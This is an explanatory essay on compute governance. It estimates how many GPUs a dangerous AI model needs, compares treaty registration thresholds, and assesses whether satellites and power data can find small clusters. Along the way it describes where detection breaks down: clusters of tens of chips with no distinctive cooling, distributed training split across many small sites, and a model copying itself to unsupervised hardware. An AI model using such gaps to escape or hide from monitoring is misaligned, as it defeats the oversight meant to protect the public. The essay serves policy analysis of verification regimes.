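# How small a GPU cluster can be before monitoring fails to find it: from thousands of chips to tens

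## The claim about thousands, hundreds and tens of GPUs

Compute governance tries to control what people do with artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. Large AI models run on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. GPUs are easier to track than programs, which anyone can copy, because they take up space, draw power and have to come from a factory. Several groups of researchers have therefore drafted international agreements under which governments would locate the relevant chips and check what their owners do with them. The rules and methods for doing this make up a monitoring regime.

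Such a regime assumes that anyone building something dangerous would need enough chips to fill buildings that inspectors can find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely.

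In late 2023, two software engineers argued online about whether governments could monitor the chips needed to run a dangerous model. One proposed registering every group of chips capable of running such a model, so that after an attack investigators could trace the model to the chips running it and bar it from every data center under human control. The other thought this would work only for a time. In the second engineer's view, while a dangerous model needs around 1,000 GPUs or more, authorities can track the data centers that hold that many without enormous trouble, although human accomplices would make it harder. Tracking would become more difficult if a model needed only around 100 GPUs, and a server with around 10 would fit unnoticed into nearly any room in a developed country.

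The disagreement is easier to assess with the registration proposal written out as an argument:

1. Nobody can run a dangerous model on fewer than N GPUs.
2. Authorities can find every group of N or more GPUs.
3. Therefore, authorities can find every group of GPUs on which anybody could run a dangerous model.

The argument is valid, but both premises depend on N. Better chips and more efficient software lower the value of N at which premise 1 is true, and each reduction makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. Neither engineer offered measurements to support premise 2 at any value of N. "Nearly any room" is an intuition about floor space, but an inspector can also examine things like electricity bills and sales records.

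Their figures for N were outsiders' extrapolations and are now out of date. The engineer who favoured registration estimated that one copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, needed about 128 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The engineer guessed that human-level performance would take 1,000, and performance clearly above it anywhere from 2,000 to 100,000. The sceptic started from an expensive consumer machine, which could already run something close to the previous generation of OpenAI's models, if slowly. GPT-4 Turbo needed roughly ten times as much computing power, and a dangerous system might need 10 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 Turbo, which gives a range of 100 to 100,000 GPUs.

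The two also differed over whether cheaper computing means smaller computing. An H100 cost perhaps $3,200 to make and sold for about $27,000, so its price could fall a long way with no change in the device. More people could then afford a dangerous cluster, but it would need the same racks, cabling and power. Inspectors would have more possible owners to consider, but no site would be harder to detect. The sceptic replied that chips also get faster, that software was improving faster still, and that a human brain manages general intelligence on about 20 watts. The brain shows that a very small N is physically possible with some technology, but not when that might happen or whether GPUs could ever do the same.

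### Chips, clusters, training and hosting

GPUs (graphics processing units) were first made for video games, but the treaty proposals mostly concern the specialised kind that companies install in data centers. The usual reference chip is the H100, which cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and has 80 GB of fast memory, compared with 16 or 32 GB on a high-end gaming card. Because chips differ so much in speed, researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

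The number of chips is easy to confuse with the number of H100-equivalents, which measures computing power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts one server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips at about 18 H100-equivalents. A drop from 16 GPUs to 7 may therefore reflect only a switch to newer chips, with about the same total computing power.

A cluster is a set of AI chips in one place, or networked to work together. Clusters matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Its operator has to split it across many chips, which must continually pass intermediate results to each other over links much faster than a home internet connection. The engineer who favoured registration relied heavily on this in 2023, arguing that thousands of gaming machines in separate homes could not together run even one copy of GPT-4 at a usable speed. The N chips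 in the argument therefore had to be in one place, where somebody might find them.

Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) over an enormous quantity of data. Hosting, also called inference, means running the finished model so that it can answer or act. A training run is measured by the total number of operations it takes, so a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^27 FLOP within two years would occupy roughly 20,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the 128 H100s in the 2023 estimate for hosting GPT-4. The comparison is loose, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would produce a larger model than GPT-4, but training clearly needs more chips than hosting.

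The 2023 claim is about hosting a model that already exists and that somebody, or the model itself, has copied to hardware nobody supervises. Much of the work on detection, including Parshall's, is about training, and so are the main limits in the draft treaties. A regime could therefore stop all new training runs and still have no way to find where an older model is running.

The engineers wrote O(1,000), O(100) and O(10), meaning "of the order of 1,000" and so on. Each figure is rounded to the nearest power of ten, so O(10) covers about 3 to 30 chips and O(100) about 30 to 300. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. This notation is looser than the computer science use of O, which describes how a program's running time grows.

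### How large each cluster is

Electricity is the most convenient measure of physical scale, because every chip needs it and nearly all of it ends up as heat that the operator must remove. Parshall starts with the H100's rating of 700 watts. Its server also contains other processors, memory, fans and power converters, and NVIDIA rates the eight-GPU server at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per GPU. Real jobs run at around 80% of that rating, or about 1 kW per GPU. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%, so sixteen chips draw about 26 kW at the meter. The range for cooling alone would put the same cluster anywhere between 21 and 34 kW, so the table below is good for comparing sizes but is not accurate to the kilowatt.

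| H100s | Physical form | Power at the meter | Equivalent in average US households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server | 13 kW | 11 |
| 16 | Two servers | 26 kW | 21 |
| 100 | About 13 servers; fits a 12-metre container | 160 kW | 130 |
| 1,000 | 125 servers | 1.6 MW | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 servers; a building of about 2,000 m² | 16 MW | 13,000 |

The container and the building come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of where enforcement of AI agreements would fail. They also count about 1 kW per chip but leave out cooling, so their 10,000-chip facility draws 10 MW, compared with 16 MW under Parshall's assumptions. This difference matters when a detection limit is stated in megawatts, because a site that draws 10 MW from the grid holds 10,000 H100s by their count and a little over 6,000 by Parshall's.

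Newer chips need somewhat less power for the same computing capacity. On Parshall's assumptions, a single air-cooled B200 server provides 18 H100-equivalents and draws about 18 kW at the meter, and the most efficient liquid-cooled design would provide 16 H100-equivalents for about 15 kW. This saves up to two-fifths of the power that H100s would use, which is small compared with the tenfold differences between the rows of the table.

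On these numbers, going from 1,000 chips to 10 reduces the electrical load from that of about 1,300 households to that of about 13. Still, a single room that uses as much electricity as 13 homes at all hours is unusual, and it needs cooling equipment to match. The claim that nearly any room would do is right about the space the server takes up, but it understates the power and cooling the server needs.

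### What a monitoring regime has to do

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They derive three tasks from it, building on a division that Scher and colleagues had already made:

- Keep monitored chips from misuse. The regime succeeds at this when no monitored facility violates the agreement.
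- Track new chips. Every new chip that counts toward the limit must go from the factory into a monitored facility.
- Find hidden capacity, meaning chips above the limit that exist already and that the regime does not know about.

Parshall divides the same problem using two older terms from arms control, correctness and completeness. Correctness means that known chips do what their owners declared, and completeness means that the authorities have accounted for all chips. Tracking chips and finding them are both part of completeness.

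A falling N affects some tasks more than others. For chips already in a monitored building, authorities can cut the power as a crude but reliable last resort. Inspectors can also examine each chip or server individually, so it matters little to them whether a violation takes 1,000 chips or 10. For new chips, the last resort is to halt production, which is conceivable because so few firms are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. There is no comparable last resort for hidden capacity, because nobody can switch off a machine without knowing where it is. The smaller the machine, the more it resembles ordinary equipment in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first. They call the size at which an enforcement measure stops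 working its breaking point.

They acknowledge that their analysis is narrow. It covers only technical feasibility, leaving out the legal and commercial obstacles that might stop a regime sooner. It also largely assumes, rather than demonstrates, that known chips can be controlled.

Tracking new chips may depend more on cluster size than the paper claims. The paper grants that diverting chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer of them, but holds that tracking does not break down at any particular cluster size. It puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If a tracking system lost one chip in every 100,000, which would be a remarkably low rate for any inventory, about 200 chips would go missing from that stock. That is too few for a dangerous model that needs 1,000 chips in one place, but enough for twenty clusters if the model needs only 10. The tolerable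 error rate therefore falls with cluster size, and a tracking system can become inadequate even if its own error rate stays the same.

The tasks also depend on each other. If tracking were perfect from the day an agreement took effect, the hidden stock could only shrink, and inspectors would be searching only for chips hidden before that day. If tracking were imperfect, more chips could be hidden after that day, so inspectors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

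### Where the proposals draw the line

Every proposal that relies on hardware needs a registration threshold, T, the cluster size above which owners must declare their chips and accept monitoring. T must be no higher than N, or some clusters able to run a dangerous model would be lawful and nobody would be looking for them. It must also be no lower than B, the breaking point of the best available combination of detection methods, or the rule would cover clusters that nobody can find. A workable regime therefore needs B ≤ T ≤ N, which no threshold can satisfy once N drops below B.

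MIRI's agreement sets the threshold, T, at 16 H100-equivalents. According to the annotated treaty draft, 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Chips count as a single cluster if they share a location, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they have been networked to work on a task together. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would therefore exceed the threshold. Clusters above the threshold must move to a declared facility. Smaller ones may stay where they are if their owners do not combine them or use them for prohibited training.

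The same draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to report runs above 10^22. For existing models, it bans further training, or post-training, above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at their theoretical peak perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and in practice longer, because no real cluster sustains its peak. But they would pass the reporting threshold in about a week and the post-training limit in about ten weeks. The 16-chip threshold therefore guards well against one small cluster training a large new model from scratch, but much less well against the same cluster modifying an existing one.

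A developer might also try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over thousands of sites, each below 16 H100-equivalents, that exchange results only occasionally. The agreement already prohibited this, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But a single site would look lawful to an inspector, and its owner could deny any connection with the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a remedy, a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is the amount in 16 H100s. This limit constrains developers because, in the usual form of this technique, each site must hold a complete copy of the model in memory. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and forces it to use five times as many sites, which gives inspectors five times as many chances to find one.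 These estimates are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to scales nobody has yet tried.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes an even lower limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, as a number that is clearly safe. The annotated draft notes that its own limit is twice as high and "likely still safe for some time yet". These authors chose low numbers because they do not know N, and the draft gives its international agency the power to revise them.

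Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name no threshold because they deal with verification methods and leave the numbers to others. Al Ramiah and colleagues limit training runs to 10^25 FLOP but do not limit cluster size. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s, and prohibit anything above 10^19, or roughly 10,000. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets the licence threshold at 10^18 and the prohibition at 10^20, about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. The proposed registration thresholds thus happen to fall close to the three sizes in the 2023 argument.

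The three proposals would therefore fail at different times. If a dangerous model came to need only 500 H100s, Aguirre's licensing rule would no longer cover the smallest cluster able to run it, however good the inspectors were. At 50, the same would be true of *A Narrow Path*. At 10, supposedly few enough to fit in nearly any room, MIRI's own limit of 16 would exempt the server from registration, so its owner would not need to hide it.

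## Measuring how many GPUs a capable model needs

Whether any of these thresholds is low enough depends on N, the smallest number of GPUs that can run a dangerous model. In 2023 both engineers had to guess N, partly because the leading models were secret. Since then, several companies have published models with a trillion parameters or more, along with instructions for running them. Anyone can now work out how many GPUs a published model needs, which depends mainly on memory, although nobody can yet say which model, if any, is dangerous.

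### The memory calculation

A GPU works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory. To host a model at a useful speed, an operator needs enough GPUs to hold all its parameters at once, plus working memory for the text that the model is processing:

GPUs needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ memory per GPU, rounded up

Developers have traditionally stored each parameter in two bytes (16 bits). Quantization stores parameters less precisely, in one byte or half a byte, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2,000 GB at two bytes each, 1,000 GB at one byte, and 500 GB at half a byte. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 25 H100s at two bytes, 13 at one byte, or 7 at half a byte.

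Working memory is usually the smaller part. AMD (2026), a GPU maker that competes with NVIDIA, reports both parts for Kimi K3, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On an eight-GPU machine, each GPU holds 205 GB of parameters and needs about 15 GB more to process one text of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The extra amount is small partly because the model is designed so that only 24 of its 93 layers keep a record that grows with the length of the text. Working memory matters mostly when a model processes many long texts at once.

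Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model selects 16 out of 896 for each token. AMD explains that all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The total number of parameters therefore determines how many chips an operator needs, while the number used per token mainly affects speed.

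An operator can run a model on fewer GPUs than are needed to hold it by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk and fetching each piece as it is needed. Fetching takes far longer than calculating, so this makes the model much slower. The figures below are for models running at a practical speed.

### What current open-weight models need

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. The table compares the calculation's results for four large open-weight models, at roughly half a byte per parameter, with the hardware that published guides recommend.

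| Model | Parameters | Size | H100s by calculation | Hardware in published guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 340 GB | 5 | 8 H100s or 4 B200s |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 1 trillion | 520 GB | 7 | 8 H100s or 4 B200s |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.78 trillion | 1,561 GB | 20 | 32 H100s or 8 AMD MI355Xs |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 | 8 recent NVIDIA GPUs |

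For Mistral Large 3, the H100 figure comes from NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, and the B200 figure comes from *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide for users of vLLM, a popular hosting program. The other guides are less authoritative. Local AI Master, a website for people who run models themselves, covers Kimi K2.6. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) covers Large 4, although its writer had not run the model. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives the H100 figure for Kimi K3.

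The H100 figures in the guides are up to 60% higher than the calculated ones because chips come in servers of eight, and hosting software usually divides a model evenly over 8, 16 or 32 chips. Rules of thumb about file size can also be slightly wrong. Kimi K3 would fill 1,400 GB at exactly half a byte per parameter, but its developers kept some parameters at higher precision, which added 160 GB. Spheron points out that this is enough to stop the model from loading on a server with eight B200s.

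In October 2026 Moonshot AI released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it should need about the same hardware. On Parshall's assumptions, thirty-two H100s would draw about 52 kW at the meter, about as much as 42 average US households.

These figures are the minimum for running the model at all. A company with paying customers needs more. According to Northflank, another hosting firm, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial use of Kimi K3 and has published no minimum. The 2023 estimate of 128 H100s for GPT-4 was probably also closer to a commercial figure than to a minimum. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed this, and even at two bytes per parameter the model would fit on 45 H100s.

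At the other extreme, CodeReport Global describes a version of Large 4, with parameters rounded to a quarter of a byte each, that runs on an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. The guide treats this as an experiment, and such coarse rounding reduces accuracy. But the computer contains no data-center GPUs, so a monitoring regime that counted only those would count zero here.

Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained the same model on 4,000 NVIDIA GPUs for about two months. That is 500 times as many chips as the eight in the hosting guide.

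Current models fall on both sides of the threshold in MIRI's draft. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in a single server of eight H100s, half the limit of 16. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100s, or eight AMD chips equivalent to roughly 20 H100s, and its parameters alone take up more than the proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB.

### How quickly the number falls

As developers find ways to get the same results from smaller models, a given level of performance requires less hardware, although the hardware that any one model needs changes little after its release.

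Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured how large a model must be to score well, using data on more than 5,000 open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given average score and found the size below which a quarter of them fell. According to the abstract, the size needed for a competitive score fell more than tenfold in a year.

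The detailed results support a slightly weaker statement. Puri tracked five score levels from 30% to 50% and reports a roughly tenfold fall in size at one of them, 35%. Sizes also fell at the other levels, but the paper does not give a figure for each. The best model in the data averaged only 52%, so the study covers models well short of the leading ones. The measure also depends on what people upload. If hobbyists publish many variants of one good small model, the lower-quartile size drops even though nobody has made models more efficient.

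Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful. Puri notes that many researchers suspect developers of tuning small models to score well on the tests. The tests also consist mostly of short questions, so a small model that matches a larger one on them may still lose track of a task that takes hours. A model acting on its own would have to manage such tasks.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, held the hardware fixed instead. In August 2025 it found that a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. Seven months later EXAONE 4.0, a model from LG with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%. Stored at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 16 GB, half the card's memory. Epoch AI gives the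 same warning about small models and benchmarks, and concludes that the real lag may be somewhat longer.

Prices have also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by a group that includes Neil Thompson of MIT, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 12 to 17 months. This is weaker evidence about the number of GPUs, because prices also fall when hosting companies compete or chips become cheaper, and neither reduces the number of GPUs a model needs.

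For the most recent models there are only forecasts. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Ahmad Osman predicted in a 2026 talk that by late 2027 a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. Osman called this conservative. It is one speaker's extrapolation, but it assumes a longer delay than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured for the previous generation.

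### One copy or thousands

The number of GPUs needed depends heavily on the kind of harm, because some kinds might take only a single copy of a model and others might take thousands of copies working at once.

A server can run many agents with one copy of the model's parameters, because it can process many separate texts in parallel and each text can be the work of a separate agent. AMD's published setup for Kimi K3 allows up to 64 texts at once on eight GPUs. At that ratio, 1,000 GPUs would support about 8,000 agents, and 100 GPUs about 800.

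This is only a rough guide. AMD chose the setting to check that the model worked, not to find the limit, and published no speeds. It also capped each text at about 16,000 tokens, which is short for an agent on a long task. With texts of a million tokens, memory would run out much sooner. After the first such text, each GPU has about 83 GiB left, and each further text takes up 13.5 GiB of that, so the server could hold seven at most. An operation with 10,000 agents would therefore need between 1,250 and 11,400 of these GPUs, depending on how much text each agent keeps in memory.

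Even an operation of that size need not be in one building. Only chips running the same copy of the model need fast links between them, so separate copies can run in separate places. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a large operation has a large site, although each additional site is another chance to find it. A smaller cluster can also do the same work over a longer period. Sixty-four agents can do as much in 100 days as 6,400 can in one day, so only harms that need many agents at the same time require a large cluster.

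Puri's simulations suggest that the smaller harms take little computing. They cover disinformation by automated accounts, deceptive emails aimed at particular people, fraud with cloned voices and extortion with fake images. Puri took the scale of each campaign from a documented case and broke it down into pieces of text, images and audio. Puri then measured the computing needed to generate each kind of content on a V100, an NVIDIA data-center chip from 2017. Ten V100s, which together have little more computing power than one H100, provided more than the highest estimate for any campaign.

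The simulations measure how much content a machine could produce, not whether anyone would believe it. All of them assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that such models are good enough to carry out the campaigns. The campaigns involve ordinary crime and political manipulation, which are serious but much less so than what the draft treaties are meant to prevent. The results provide little evidence about the 2023 claim, which concerned a model capable enough to be dangerous on its own.

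Puri accepts that controls on hardware can limit harm by keeping campaigns small when the threat is something like drone swarms or mass surveillance, where more computing directly means more damage. But a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, which some researchers think influenced the result, involved only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Designing a deadly pathogen might take very little computing and still be catastrophic. For harms like these, N should be the minimum number of GPUs needed to host one copy of the model, because the need for more GPUs to run thousands of agents offers no protection.

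Lowering the threshold far enough to cover such small machines would subject many laboratories and businesses to the rule. Puri also measured several legitimate uses, including protein research and the transcription of customer calls, and each needed more computing than any of the simulated campaigns.

### Whether the number is falling for the most dangerous models

The measured declines all apply to levels of performance that earlier models had already reached, while the most capable models have been getting larger. Moonshot's flagship Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, released three months later, has 2.78 trillion. The smallest H100 cluster in the published guides grew from 8 GPUs for K2.6 to 32 for K3. Mistral's flagship grew by more than half in under a year. *The Price of Progress* similarly reports that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks has come only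 from more expensive models.

Developers also use more computing power for each answer than they once did. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they reply, and coding agents often go through millions of tokens on one task. If dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models, and only when those models can reason at length, the hardware needed to run the most dangerous existing model may be growing.

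The usual reply is that any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one, still needs less hardware over time. Large 4 came out three months after Kimi K3 and has 38% as many parameters, yet it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Kimi K3 scored 21%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis produced these results and Mistral published them. Companies choose flattering results to publish, but this gap is large. Computing per answer can also fall. Large 4 tied with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

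Longer reasoning also need not raise N much. It somewhat increases working memory, but the parameters take up the same space however long the reasoning runs. An operator with the minimum hardware gets the same answer as one with more GPUs, but later. The extra computing requires more GPUs only if the operator needs answers quickly or needs many agents at once.

Larger models need more memory, but newer chips have more of it, which partly offsets the models' growth. An MI355X has 288 GiB of memory, nearly four times as much as an H100. Kimi K2.6 needed a server with eight H100s, and Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large, needs a server with eight MI355Xs. Inspectors who counted chips would see no difference between the two servers, although the second has about two and a half times the computing power.

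The two sides are partly talking about different capabilities. Some capabilities are dangerous no matter what models other people have. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous years later, when it would need much less hardware. Other capabilities are dangerous only while defenders lack better models. A model that can break into most computer systems today may be nearly harmless once defenders have used better models to repair those systems, so the level of capability that counts as dangerous rises with the best models, and N need not fall. Puri makes a similar distinction, noting that AI has shown promise in defending against digital attacks, but that designing and releasing a pathogen may be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine. The argument that N keeps falling is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

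### What models on tens of GPUs can already do

Nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous in the sense the treaties intend. The best available substitute is to compare models that fit on tens of GPUs with the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of just four months. This lag is only indirect evidence about hardware, because open-weight developers have kept up partly by making their models bigger.

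Governments have looked most closely at hacking, and their results changed quickly during 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

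These gaps amounted to only months of delay. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at 6 to 7 months in October. The same page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

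By December, an open-weight model had caught up with that summer's closed models. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI treats Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as representing the best closed models of that month.

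The July and December tests were different, so we cannot tell from the scores exactly how much Moonshot's model improved. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3, so an operator could replace one with the other on the same machine. Any gains came from further training. An inspector who had listed every cluster able to run Kimi K3 in July would have found no physical change in those clusters in November, when the stronger version became available to download.

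Hacking a simulated network is also only one of the abilities a model would need to be dangerous on its own. These tests do not show whether it could keep itself running on unsupervised hardware, pay for electricity or recruit human help. If the best closed models of June 2026 were dangerous because of their hacking ability, these tests imply that N is already at most 32 H100s, or a single server with eight newer chips. If a dangerous model has to be much more capable than those models, N could be higher or lower, and it cannot be measured yet because no published model is that capable.

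## What satellites and aircraft can see at each size

If a dangerous model can run on tens of GPUs, a monitoring regime has to find clusters of that size. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would use satellites in the search. A government can photograph another country from orbit without permission, but it needs permission to send inspectors or aircraft. One of the six proposals is *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), in which Wasil, Reed and colleagues expected commercial satellites to pick out specialised cooling units. They called infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because computing gives off heat that is hard to mask.

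According to Koopmanschap and Barten, none of the eight worked out the size below which these methods would miss a cluster. In their own July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that size for each method.

### Why the search starts with cooling

A satellite cannot see the GPUs inside a building, so analysts look at the equipment on and around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute catalogues large AI data centers, distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse.

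Koopmanschap and Barten focus on cooling because the type of equipment changes with the amount of heat. The largest sites often use cooling towers, which release heat into the air through fans several metres across. Mid-sized sites tend to use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with rows of smaller fans on top. Small sites can rely on the packaged air-conditioning units that shops and offices use.

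Analysts need sharp images to see this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists says most data-center features require a resolution of 50 cm, meaning that each pixel covers a square of ground 50 cm across. The fans on air-cooled chillers show up clearly only at resolutions finer than about 30 cm. Commercial images cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering a country the size of France once would cost from about $8 million to well over $100 million. A government could afford that, but it would then have to decide which buildings to visit.

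Epoch AI also estimates a site's size from its cooling capacity, which it calculates from the number and diameter of the fans. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of the power that computing equipment draws to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

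These estimates are accurate enough to check a declaration. If an owner declared 5,000 chips and the roof carried enough cooling for 50,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit. A smaller site needs very little cooling equipment. Each fan at the Omaha site handles about 15 MW, and 10,000 H100s give off about 10 MW, so one such fan would be enough for all of them.

### From 10,000 chips to 16

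Koopmanschap and Barten describe the cooling that a cluster would need at three sizes and compare it with surveys of ordinary American buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
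| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% |
| 100 | 100 kW | Two to six air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% |

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster's cooling looks too big for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, while cooling towers are mostly found at buildings many times that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider an array of towers beside such a small building anomalous. The low percentage of buildings with cooling towers is less persuasive on its own, because 3% of the 5.9 million commercial buildings that Parshall reports in the United States is still around 175,000. An inspector would have to look for unusually large towers, because some ordinary buildings have smaller ones on their roofs, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

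Real data centers also vary more than the table suggests. OpenAI's enormous site in Abilene, Texas, is conspicuous because it has long rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* covers a site much closer to the limit, with 16 MW of computing equipment and about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show 17 cooling units already on the roof of one unfinished building.

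Amazon's standard data center is harder to spot because it has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI recognises these buildings partly because Amazon has built others like them, which would not help with a one-off design. Epoch AI expects buildings like Amazon's to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

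At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment no longer looks unusual. A typical 300-ton air-cooled chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so the cluster needs only one or two. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, so an inspector would again face about 175,000 candidates, this time without an odd shape to narrow them down.

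A cluster of 100 chips needs only air conditioning of a type found on about 2.5 million American commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it has no distinctive external sign. Parshall expects that a home containing 16 chips, MIRI's proposed registration threshold, would probably need a second air-conditioning unit and would have to run it all year. That unit might be the only visible difference, and a photograph that showed it would not show whether it was running in winter.

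Small clusters also lack the signs of construction that analysts rely on. Repeated satellite images show land being cleared, walls going up and roofs going on, often over several years. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW partly because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers, where there may be no visible construction.

### A test with four small sites

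The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes mainly from *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a project by Joshua Clymer that tested whether a program could recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

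Four misses are weak evidence of how often such a program would fail. A program that could recognise a third of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in five. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. That is equivalent to between about 2,000 and 10,000 H100s, depending partly on how much power goes to cooling.

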